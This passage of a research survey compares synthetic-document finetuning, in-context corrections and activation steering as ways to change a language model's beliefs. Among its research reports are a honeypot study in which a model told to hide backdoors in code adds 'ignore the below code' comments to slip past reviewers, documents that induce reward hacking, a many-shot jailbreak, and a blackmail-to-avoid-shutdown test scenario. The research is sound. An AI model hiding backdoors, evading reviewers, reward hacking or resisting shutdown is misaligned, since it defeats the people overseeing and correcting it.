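1. **Universe context.** The developer describes a world where bakers use 450°F, with background, supporting reasons and some implications.
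2. **Key facts.** A language model condenses the context into short statements.
3. **Document types.** For each key fact, the model lists the kinds of text that might mention it, such as recipes, oven manuals and news stories.
4. **Document ideas.** The model expands each type into specific plans, for example a manual for a particular oven.
5. **Drafts.** The model writes several documents for each idea, with the universe context in front of it.
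6. **Revision.** The model criticises and rewrites each draft, removing placeholders and any sentence that gives the true temperature.
7. **Mixing.** The developer adds ordinary web pages and puts a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. The trained model sees the tag but doesn't learn to produce it. Without the web pages and the tag, it tends to bring up baking temperatures in unrelated conversations.
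8. **Training.** The target model trains on the documents as in pretraining, usually in a single pass.

Steps 7 and 8 follow Slocum and colleagues' version. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts with 11 key facts and generates 75 document types for each fact, 40 ideas for each type and 1 to 10 documents for each idea. That comes to 33,000 ideas and around 180,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that very implausible claims needed more. Their standard 40,000 documents contained about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per claim to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

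The documents have to agree with the universe context and support the claim clearly, but they don't have to be realistic. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues swapped the people and institutions in the documents for famous ones, or removed them, and neither change had much effect.

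Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Surprisingly, this weakened belief only in the most absurd claims. The trained models could recognise such documents as false when asked, but learned the content anyway. Models did not come to believe a claim when they were trained on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend it was true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model then learns the claim as part of a role, separately from what it says when answering normally.

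### What Wang and colleagues taught models

Wang and colleagues tested 12 false claims, four in each of three groups. The first group concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion AI project called Gateway in place of the real $500 billion Stargate. The second changed earlier events, such as the bidding for the 2034 football World Cup, which had twelve bidders in the false version and only Saudi Arabia in reality. The third was "egregiously false", and included an inverse cube law of gravity and arithmetic whose results depend on location. They mainly used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and repeated the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model.

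Four tests measured the model's belief in the claim. One was a multiple-choice quiz on the claim's details, and in another, the model had to choose between the true and the false version. A third consisted of open questions. In the hardest, Generative Distinguish, the model read full descriptions of both versions and had to reason about which was more likely to be true.

Training raised belief on the first three tests in all three groups. Scores on Generative Distinguish fell steadily as the claims became less plausible, and the most absurd claims largely failed that test. The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised that this law was wrong when it saw it described alongside the inverse square law. If belief is defined as consistent behaviour, the model at most partly believed the claim.

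The successes with recent events are less impressive because Wang and colleagues picked surprising news, so the false version was often more plausible even to the untrained model. Their results on true claims are more useful for correcting a model. They trained one model on real news articles about events that could not have been in its earlier training data, and another on synthetic documents with the same number of tokens. The synthetic documents taught the news about as well as the real ones.

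More capable models were no less likely to believe the false claims. Belief in the egregious claims stayed roughly level from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Slocum and colleagues later found that belief stayed level or rose with size across open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. But all of these models are well behind current ones, and Wang and colleagues caution that more advanced models might recover the truth through introspection or a better understanding of the world.

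They also tested two uses for safety. In the first, they taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false instructions for four dangerous tasks, including making methamphetamine. The model initially still refused such requests. When a prompt with 400 examples of compliance got it to comply, it almost always gave the false instructions.

The second was a honeypot, a situation that tempts a misbehaving model into giving itself away. Wang and colleagues told a model to hide backdoors in the code it wrote, and trained it on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment like "ignore the below code". The model sometimes began adding such comments, which would make its backdoors easier to find. It had apparently combined the claim with its instructions and inferred that the comments would help it get backdoors past reviewers. Yet its score on Generative Distinguish was near zero, so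 it acted on a claim that it rejected when asked to compare both versions. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so this experiment gives no particular reason to prefer training on documents.

### Does the model infer the consequences, or do the documents contain them?

Training a model on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F teaches it more than the temperature. Some documents will mention shorter baking times, and others will cover burns or worn-out heating elements. If the model then gives the right advice on bakery safety, it may have reasoned from the temperature, or it may remember a document about bakery safety, in which case the model that wrote the document did the reasoning. The tests don't separate these possibilities well, because Wang and colleagues generated both the documents and the questions from the same universe context.

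Slocum and colleagues' experiment on diversity fits both explanations. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Diversity hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in practical tasks, questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates. The paraphrases contained the implications in the universe context, so stating a few consequences is evidently not enough. But diverse documents both add further consequences and use the claim in more ways, and the experiment doesn't show which helped.

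A fairer test would keep the consequences out of the training text. Zhang, Li and Wu's second corpus comes close. In it, no passage directly stated that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. A passage would instead give each of several cities a colour, then say that the capital of Andoria has the colour that happened to be Copperton's. To predict the text, the model had to use the fact, and simple word association was no help. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

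| Question type | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning with common sense | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Each passage dealt with a single fact, so none connected Andoria with lions, and the model must have put the two facts together itself. This is the best evidence that the right kind of text can teach a fact in a form the model reasons from. It also makes Slocum and colleagues' explanation more credible, because SDF corpora contain many documents that use a claim without announcing it. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, have their generator write some documents that state the claim outright and others that assume it or mention it in passing. But the facts about Andoria were new and contradicted nothing the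 model knew, so replacing a well-supported belief may be harder.

When Zhang, Li and Wu reset parts of the model to their earlier weights, they found that the model's ability to use the facts depended on changes in the lowest third of its layers. This is a little puzzling, because work on weight edits suggested that a model also needs a fact in its deeper layers to use it in the second step of a question. Training may change how the lower layers pass on information in ways that a single edit doesn't, but nobody has established this.

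Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about roughly a thousand false claims, with each document's claim in the prompt. They then put a new claim in the prompt, without training the model on any documents about that claim. On questions about consequences and numerical estimates, the model used most kinds of new claim nearly as often as models trained on 10,000 documents about the claim. Events after the training cutoff were an exception. So a model can work out many of these consequences from one sentence, and SDF's good scores on such questions don't have to come from memorised answers. But the claim was in the prompt throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that a model reasons equally well from a claim that is only in its weights.

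Behaviour also provides preliminary evidence. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, so the model had to get from a description to an action. Training on them could raise or lower the model's own rate of reward hacking, depending on what they claimed. It is less clear how far documents can shape a model's values. Anthropic uses them in aligning Claude, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that learning to reward hack can cause.

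These results make it likely that models do some of the inference themselves, at least when the consequence is a step or two away. They don't show how much of SDF's success this explains. One could test this directly by listing a claim's consequences in advance, splitting them into two halves, deleting every document that mentions any consequence in one half, and comparing the model's answers on the two halves.

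### Getting the model to use what it has learned

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has used SDF heavily and found a problem that supports the coverage explanation. Its models could often recall an implanted claim when asked about it, but their reasoning and actions in the test did not change. Recall in the test improved a lot when the researchers wrote documents closer to the task. For example, documents saying that European regulators like cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrites a particular program, but documents saying that European rules require error handling in exactly that type of program are more likely to.

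In the second case, the developer has already drawn the conclusion that the model was supposed to draw. The model may have been able to draw it too, but failed to recall the claim during the task, as people sometimes do. Either way, a developer who wants a correction to change behaviour can't rely on checking that the model gives the right answer when asked. Apollo's researchers mostly worked with two open models of 20 and 120 billion parameters, and think that larger models may need less help.

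They also changed how they trained the models. They removed the tag from the start of the documents and, in some experiments, left out the ordinary web pages, because the tag and the pages both make the model less likely to bring up the claim. Their most effective change was to put prompts from the test at the start of the training documents, but this badly damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation, so they largely stopped doing it. With total training fixed at about 20 million tokens, three passes through a smaller set of documents often worked better than one pass through a larger set.

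Generating so much text caused other problems. One of Apollo's collections mentioned a character called Sarah Chen 439,000 times before the researchers listed names to avoid and supplied random ones. Some trained models also no longer ended their replies properly and continued into nonsense, which happened in 2 to 10% of responses from the 120-billion-parameter model. The tag and the web pages were meant to keep a model from mentioning a claim where it is irrelevant. Without them, a model that readily applies the claim where it matters will also tend to mention it where it doesn't.

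## The view that models reason best from what they are told in the conversation

Apollo's models could often recall a trained claim when asked about it but still leave it out of their work. A claim in the prompt is harder to overlook, because the model processes the whole prompt each time it answers. On this view, models reason best from what is in the prompt, so corrections belong there. Several experiments support this account of how models reason, but it is less clear that models believe what they read in the prompt.

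### Why a fact in the prompt is easy to use

If the prompt contains the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, attention can retrieve "Rome" at any layer that uses it, whereas an ordinary weight edit leaves the old answer in the deeper layers. The model can also attend to its earlier output, so each conclusion it writes can serve as a premise for the next.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues turned this into an editing method they called in-context knowledge editing. The developer puts a prompt that states the new fact in front of the question, according to *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which looks for a much shorter prompt with the same effect. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the prompt has to spread the change to related questions without disturbing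 unrelated answers. The prompt therefore also contains three kinds of worked examples, which a search tool selects.

The usual evidence that prompts beat weight edits on ripple effects comes from a cruder prompt, which Cohen and colleagues wrote for their own benchmark. It begins "Imagine that", states the new fact and then asks the question. On average, this beat ROME by 29 points with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. For LLaMA on popular subjects, the prompt was better both at spreading the change and at leaving the subject's other facts alone. The score for logical generalisation was 57.2% with the prompt and 22.0% after a ROME edit, and the score for preserving other facts was 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% after the edit.

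The comparison probably makes prompting look slightly better than it is, because the benchmark excludes edits that failed. Cohen and colleagues left out GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because at most 20% of their prompted edits were usable. GPT-3, despite its 175 billion parameters, scored only 31.0% on logical generalisation for popular subjects, well below the smaller LLaMA. In a sample of such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA. Declining may be reasonable, because a hypothetical change to one fact can leave it unclear what else would be different.

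### The same facts in a prompt and in training data

A fairer way to compare context with training is to give the model the same information both ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either finetuned the model on a set of facts or put the same set in its prompt, then asked questions that required some inference.

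One dataset was Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented celebrities, which finetuned models had learned but failed to reverse. With the facts in the prompt, Gemini answered the reversed questions almost perfectly. After finetuning on the facts instead, it got almost none right, because it always chose the names it had learned to produce in training, regardless of the description.

The other sets used nonsense words, so earlier training could not help. In one, the model read 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Putting the comparisons in the prompt again worked better than finetuning, but by a smaller margin. On syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp), finetuning did better than chance, and the prompt did much better than finetuning. The largest set described 110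 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The prompt had a moderate advantage there, but it barely helped with categories about which the articles gave only one fact. Finetuned models could reverse some facts in this set, possibly because they could work out the answer from related facts.

Lampinen and colleagues then combined the methods. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write down what followed from it, and added these inferences to the finetuning data. Finetuning on the enlarged set often worked better than putting the data in the prompt. This resembles the earlier methods that train a model on its own deductions, and it weakens the case for keeping a correction in the prompt permanently. A developer can have the model work out the consequences of a correction in the prompt, then train it on them. The model also did worse as the prompt grew, which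 is partly why Lampinen and colleagues included only one document in eight from the largest sets.

They tested only one model, which is now old, though other researchers had already found the same failure to reverse facts in several models. The greater limitation for this report is that models have no prior beliefs about femp and glon. A correction usually contradicts something the model already believes, so it matters how the model weighs the correction against that belief.

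### How much a model's existing view counts

A model's final answer shows only part of a prompt's effect. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 500 falsehoods, such as "The official language of Brazil is French", and then asked it about each fact. In its basic form, their score is the probability of the false answer ("French") with the statement in the prompt minus its probability without it. Some statements raised that probability a great deal without making the false answer the model's first choice. Using the score, they also found that contradictory information has more influence at the start or end of a prompt than in the middle, a difference that did not appear in the final answers.

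Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a law for how these probabilities change. Let q(y) be the probability the model gives to answer y before it sees a message, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Then

log p(y) = (1 + a) × log q(y) + φ(y) + constant

The term φ is a boost for the answer that the message proposes, and is zero for every other answer. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number 1 + a is the weight the model gives to its earlier view. For the proposed answer v against any other answer y, the law becomes

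odds after = (odds before)^(1 + a) × boost factor

where the boost factor is φ with the logarithm undone.

A rational receiver, one that follows Bayes' rule, has a = 0. It counts its earlier view exactly once and multiplies the odds by r / ((1 − r) × ν), where r is the probability that the source is right and ν is the probability that the source gives this particular answer when it is wrong. If a is negative, the model partly discards its earlier view, however reliable the source is.

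Kawada and Kellis's example is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator that reports 137. Suppose the model starts at 80% for 127 and 10% each for 137 and 117. Suppose also that the calculator is right half the time, and when it is wrong it shows one of four wrong numbers with equal probability. The boost factor is then 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.25) = 4. The result depends on the weight:

| Weight on the earlier view (1 + a) | 127 (correct) | 137 (reported) | 117 |
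|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 (rational) | 61.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.65 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.20 | 23.3% | 61.4% | 15.3% |

The rational receiver becomes less sure but keeps the right answer. With the lower weights, the model switches to the calculator's answer. It also becomes more confident in 117, which nobody proposed, because giving the earlier view less weight shrinks all the differences in confidence between answers.

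Kawada and Kellis measured the log-odds between a proposed wrong answer and the correct one, with and without the message. They took the slope of the log-odds with the message against the log-odds without it as the weight a model gives its earlier view. This weight was too low in every model they measured. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across nine open models on arithmetic, and from 0.13 to 0.69 across 51 other combinations of model and subject, including word problems, logic and physics.

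The boosts were also far larger than 4, typically multiplying the proposed answer's odds by at least 1,000. A large boost can be rational, because a decent calculator could show thousands of wrong numbers and rarely shows any particular one. The discount is harder to defend, and it matters most when the model was nearly certain. If a model initially rates 137 a million times less likely than 127, and the report boosts 137's odds by a factor of 1,000, a rational receiver would still favor 127 by 1,000 to 1, but a model with a weight of 0.4 gives odds of about 4 to 1 for 137.

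How persuasive a message is also depends on its source. The weight on the earlier view was between 0.00 and 0.44 when the number came from a tool, and between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user stated it. Users were more persuasive when they wrote "my calculator showed" the answer than when they wrote that they believed it. Since the model can only go by the text, anyone who can write into the conversation can make a claim more persuasive by attributing it to a calculator.

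If each message discounts the model's view again, the weight of the original view shrinks to (1 + a)² after two messages and (1 + a)ⁿ after n messages. Kawada and Kellis tested this with two messages. As the law predicts, a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and later messages counted for more than earlier ones. For a rational receiver with independent sources, the order would make no difference. Contrary to the law, the models largely ignored exact repeats.

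The law is an approximation, because some of the boost also goes to answers close to the proposed one. It also describes the answer a model gives, which may not be the one it would defend. In another experiment, Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles in which each variable must be true or false and every condition on a list must hold. These puzzles are hard to solve, but it is easy to check a proposed solution. When the message proposed a solution that broke a condition, the models adopted it 93 to 100% of the time. Yet when they judged the same solutions separately, with space to work through them, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90%, and Qwen3-32B, which had adopted every one when solving the puzzles, rejected them all.

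If belief requires consistent behaviour, these models did not believe the answers they gave. This may be partly because they reasoned so little before answering. In related science problems, ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available for reasoning. Gemma-4-31B sometimes used more, and it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when its reasoning was short and 21% when it was long. Current reasoning models reason at much greater length, so they may check more of what they read. The experiments did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters.

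### Revising a conclusion when a premise changes

Some corrections only remove the reason for an old answer, without supplying a new one. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tests this with short logic problems. A model might read that every employee has a badge and that Ana is an employee, and conclude that Ana has a badge. If the premise about Ana is then removed, the model should change its answer to "uncertain".

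In each episode, the model gives a conclusion, one premise changes, and the model answers again. The change may add support, remove support, add a fact that defeats the conclusion or add something irrelevant. Dhanda calls it *inertia* when a model that was right at first keeps an answer it should change, and *over-flip* when it changes an answer it should keep.

| Model | Episodes | Right at first | Right after the change | Inertia | Over-flip | Answers "uncertain" |
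|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% |

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the change added support for the conclusion, and wrong every time it removed support or defeated the conclusion. The smallest model gained from the change only because it answered "uncertain" to everything, which is sometimes the correct answer.

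This seems to be the opposite of the arithmetic result, where models gave up their own view too easily. The arithmetic messages, however, contained an answer the model could copy. When a premise is withdrawn, the prompt doesn't contain the new answer, but the model's old conclusion is still in the conversation. If that explains the difference, a developer who corrects a model through its prompt should state the new conclusion as well as withdraw the old evidence. The evidence is thin, though. In a set of 20, one episode changes the result by five percentage points, the models are tiny by current standards, and Dhanda's scoring didn't let them reason in writing before answering.

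### Debate, persuasion and mere reading

A long conversation may contain hundreds of statements, few of them meant as corrections. Geng and colleagues measured how much such statements change a model's views on questions without an agreed answer. They tested debate and persuasion using safety requests and moral dilemmas on which two models disagreed. In a debate both models argued their side, and in persuasion one model tried to convince the other over ten rounds. They tested reading and research using 51 political survey questions. The model either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or searched the web for material itself.

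They measured stated positions and behaviour before and after. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of stated positions that shifted and the second is the percentage for behaviour. The persuasion column covers arguments that relied on relevant facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
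| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

What a model reads in a conversation can change what it does as well as what it says. The abstract concludes that behaviour changes in line with stated belief, but the body of the paper calls the two partly misaligned. In debate and persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often. In one-sided persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. The percentages are also totals, so similar figures for stated position and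 behaviour don't show that a model changed both on the same questions.

Geng and colleagues tested whether models that changed their answers after reading did so because of good arguments in the texts. They blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4 shifted on 90% of questions after reading conservative texts, and still on 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. Giving it only the ten most relevant sentences produced a shift of 76.7%. With DeepSeek V3.1, the effects were small and went in both directions. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. The test isn't conclusive, because a long book still contains plenty of relevant material after 200 deletions, but it is some evidence against the idea that models weigh reasons one by one.

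### The objection that the model is playing along

The main objection to this approach is that a model can use a claim without accepting it. Cohen and colleagues' prompt asks the model to imagine the change. A model that works out the consequences has reasoned well, but it need not believe the claim, just as a novelist can work out what would follow if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome without believing that it does. The logic puzzle results are harder to explain as pretending, because nobody asked the models to pretend and they still gave answers that they rejected when checking.

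For some purposes this hardly matters. A company that puts its new returns policy in the prompt wants the chatbot to apply the policy, and doesn't care whether the chatbot would defend it. It is even useful if the chatbot cites the source of the information. People also cite sources for things they firmly believe, so a mention of the prompt doesn't prove that the model is pretending.

Whether a model believes a claim or merely goes along with it matters when someone challenges the claim, or when the model decides that the instruction to accept it no longer applies. The difference is especially important to researchers who want to see how a model behaves when it believes, say, that nobody is testing it. A model that merely goes along with this claim may still behave as it thinks it should in a test.

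### Training a model to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger had this objection in mind when they used a method called prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains a model on documents with each document's claim in the prompt. The claim goes between special markers, called a facts tag, and the aim is a single model that believes whatever the tag contains. Some documents were about true claims, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant, to keep the model from changing its answers when it shouldn't.

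They then put new claims in the tag and measured the belief rate, which is how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt in its answer or reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of claims. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which makes the test easier. On claims from two public datasets, the rate started lower and reached about 0.6 after 4,000 training claims.

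The belief was weaker when a user challenged it. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. After both challenges, the original model still asserted the tagged claim in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Models trained on thousands of documents about a single claim still asserted that claim even more often.

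Because a model could learn to act as if it believed a claim, Sutradhar and Roger also looked at its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the model's final output and translates that activation into words. They counted how many of the ten strongest words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so by this measure it no longer distinguished false claims from true ones.

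This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but the readout has two weaknesses. Training also lowered it for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 words to about 0.3, so the model may have become less likely to register any falsehood in its prompt. Among the claims in the tag, a low readout did not predict which ones the trained model would defend when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger added another training stage to stop the model from citing the tag. The model answered questions, a second model judged the answers, and training reinforced those that used the claim without naming its source. The belief rate rose, and the share of conversations in which the model withstood push-back rose from 47% to 55%. But the judge rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate measures, which Sutradhar and Roger warn makes the results harder to trust. They also warn that the model may simply have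 learned not to mention the tag, without believing the claim any more than before.

The method has not yet helped much with safety testing. In a scenario where a model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, stating that the situation was real did not clearly change the model's behaviour, whether the statement was in the tag or elsewhere in the prompt. The method may also be less effective at changing the beliefs of larger models. After this training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on about 90% of new claims, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt, which suggests that it was mostly following the tag.

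## The view that changing activations can change what a model reasons from

A model can follow a statement in its prompt without believing it. Activation steering gives the model no statement to follow or cite, because the developer changes the numbers the model computes with. Supporters of this approach argue that a change in the right place works like a change of premise, with later layers using the new value to compute what follows from it. Steering might instead just make a particular answer more likely. Many steering experiments check only the answer, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

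### How a direction is made and used

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the usual recipe for a direction, which uses the activations at one layer and at the last token of each text, as a subtraction:

d = average activation on the first set − average activation on the second set

While the model runs, the developer replaces the activation h at that layer with h + m·d. The number m sets the strength of the change, and a negative m pushes the activation towards the second set. This method assumes that each concept has its own direction and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, so that adding more of one does not change the others.

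In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied this recipe to truth. They first looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They ran the model on a prompt containing the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" to make the statement true and ran it again. They then copied activations from the second run into the first, one at a time. The model's answer changed when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, or just before the answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed to hold a summary of whether it was true, so Marks and Tegmark computed their direction from those.

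They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones. Then they gave LLaMA-2 models a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label, and shifted the activations at the end of the new statement. A score of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones (or the reverse). The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 and 0.95. The direction isn't specific to geography, since it came from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, while the test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words.

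Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, separated true statements from false ones about as accurately but scored only 0.33 and 0.52 in the smaller model. A good truth probe can therefore be poor for steering. A direction made from text that had no factual content and ended in either likely or unlikely words scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also very probable text. Some of the effect may come from making a statement seem likely.

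This test changes the verdict on one statement but doesn't measure whether the verdicts on related statements change too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave Llama2-13b school science questions with supporting premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, followed by a hypothesis, such as that its shortest day is in December. Without changing the text, they pushed the premises' activations towards "false" and measured where the hypothesis then lay along the same direction. Hypotheses that followed from the premises moved towards "false", and hypotheses that contradicted them moved towards "true", as they should.

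The largest change was only about ten percentage points. When Schouten and colleagues instead changed the 7-billion-parameter version's text to describe the premises as incorrect, the probability of a hypothesis that followed from them fell by a little over 30 points. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but steering a premise seems to affect its consequences only weakly. The measurement also covers the model's internal assessment of the hypothesis, not its answers. Some of the directions tracked truth poorly, since an unrelated premise affected the hypothesis about as much as a relevant one.

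### Swapping one concept for another

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) steered something more specific than truth, replacing one concept with another in the middle of the model's reasoning. They found a direction for each concept with the Jacobian lens, the tool that Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words like "false". For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations there would change the model's final state, averaged across 1,000 prompts. This gave them one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along a token's direction makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later.

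To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how far the activation points along each of the two directions, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation as it was:

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V contains the two directions, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. The swap happens at every token and across a band of layers.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the answer followed the swap in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

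The direction for "ant" might already partly encode "6", in which case the swap would push the model straight to that answer. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the new animal to work out the number of legs.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether one swap could change the answers to several questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency became the yuan. Since a single edit changed every answer, Anthropic concludes that the model answers these questions using one shared representation of the country. An ordinary weight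 edit does nearly the opposite, leaving the old fact in the deeper layers, where the model can still draw on it to answer some questions.

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the experiments on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The answer changed to match the swap in 42% of the 192 trials and in 52% of two-step questions, so the effect isn't unique to Claude.

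The swaps also failed to change some behaviour that depends on the concept. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
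| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed in nearly every trial, while the last two barely changed. Similarly, a swap changed the model's count of the characters in a line from 46 to 65, but not where the model broke its own lines. Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic, by analogy with things people do without thinking. A model that calls a passage French and continues it in Spanish has not consistently changed its belief about the passage, though it does reason from the new value when a question requires reasoning.

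Their results may also explain why ordinary steering vectors are inefficient. They made a direction for each unspoken concept by subtracting averages, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers over 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

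The main limitation of using a swap to correct a belief is that it replaces a concept, not a claim. Swapping "Paris" for "Rome" while a model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower would probably put the tower in Italy, but the same swap during a question about the Louvre would probably move the Louvre there too. A developer would have to detect when the tower's location matters and apply the swap only then. The experiments are good evidence that models can reason from an altered internal premise, but they don't give developers a way to store a corrected fact.

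### When the model works the old answer out again

Steering doesn't change the prompt, so a later layer may recover the original concept from it. Wang and Reid observed this in Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes each text through the same 48 layers four times. When they swapped concepts in every pass from the second onwards, the answer changed to match in 38% of trials, compared with 21% when they swapped them only in the second pass. In the failed trials, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 among possible outputs by the end of the second pass, then fell to 44, while the original answer returned to first.

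Later layers can also cancel steering in an ordinary model, which has no repeated passes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B's judgement of the emotions in short stories. Steering one layer with directions from linear probes didn't work because later layers cancelled the change, so the researchers had to steer seven layers together. Directions made by subtracting averages worked at a single layer. A developer who sees no effect from steering therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

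### Steering as a change in prior odds

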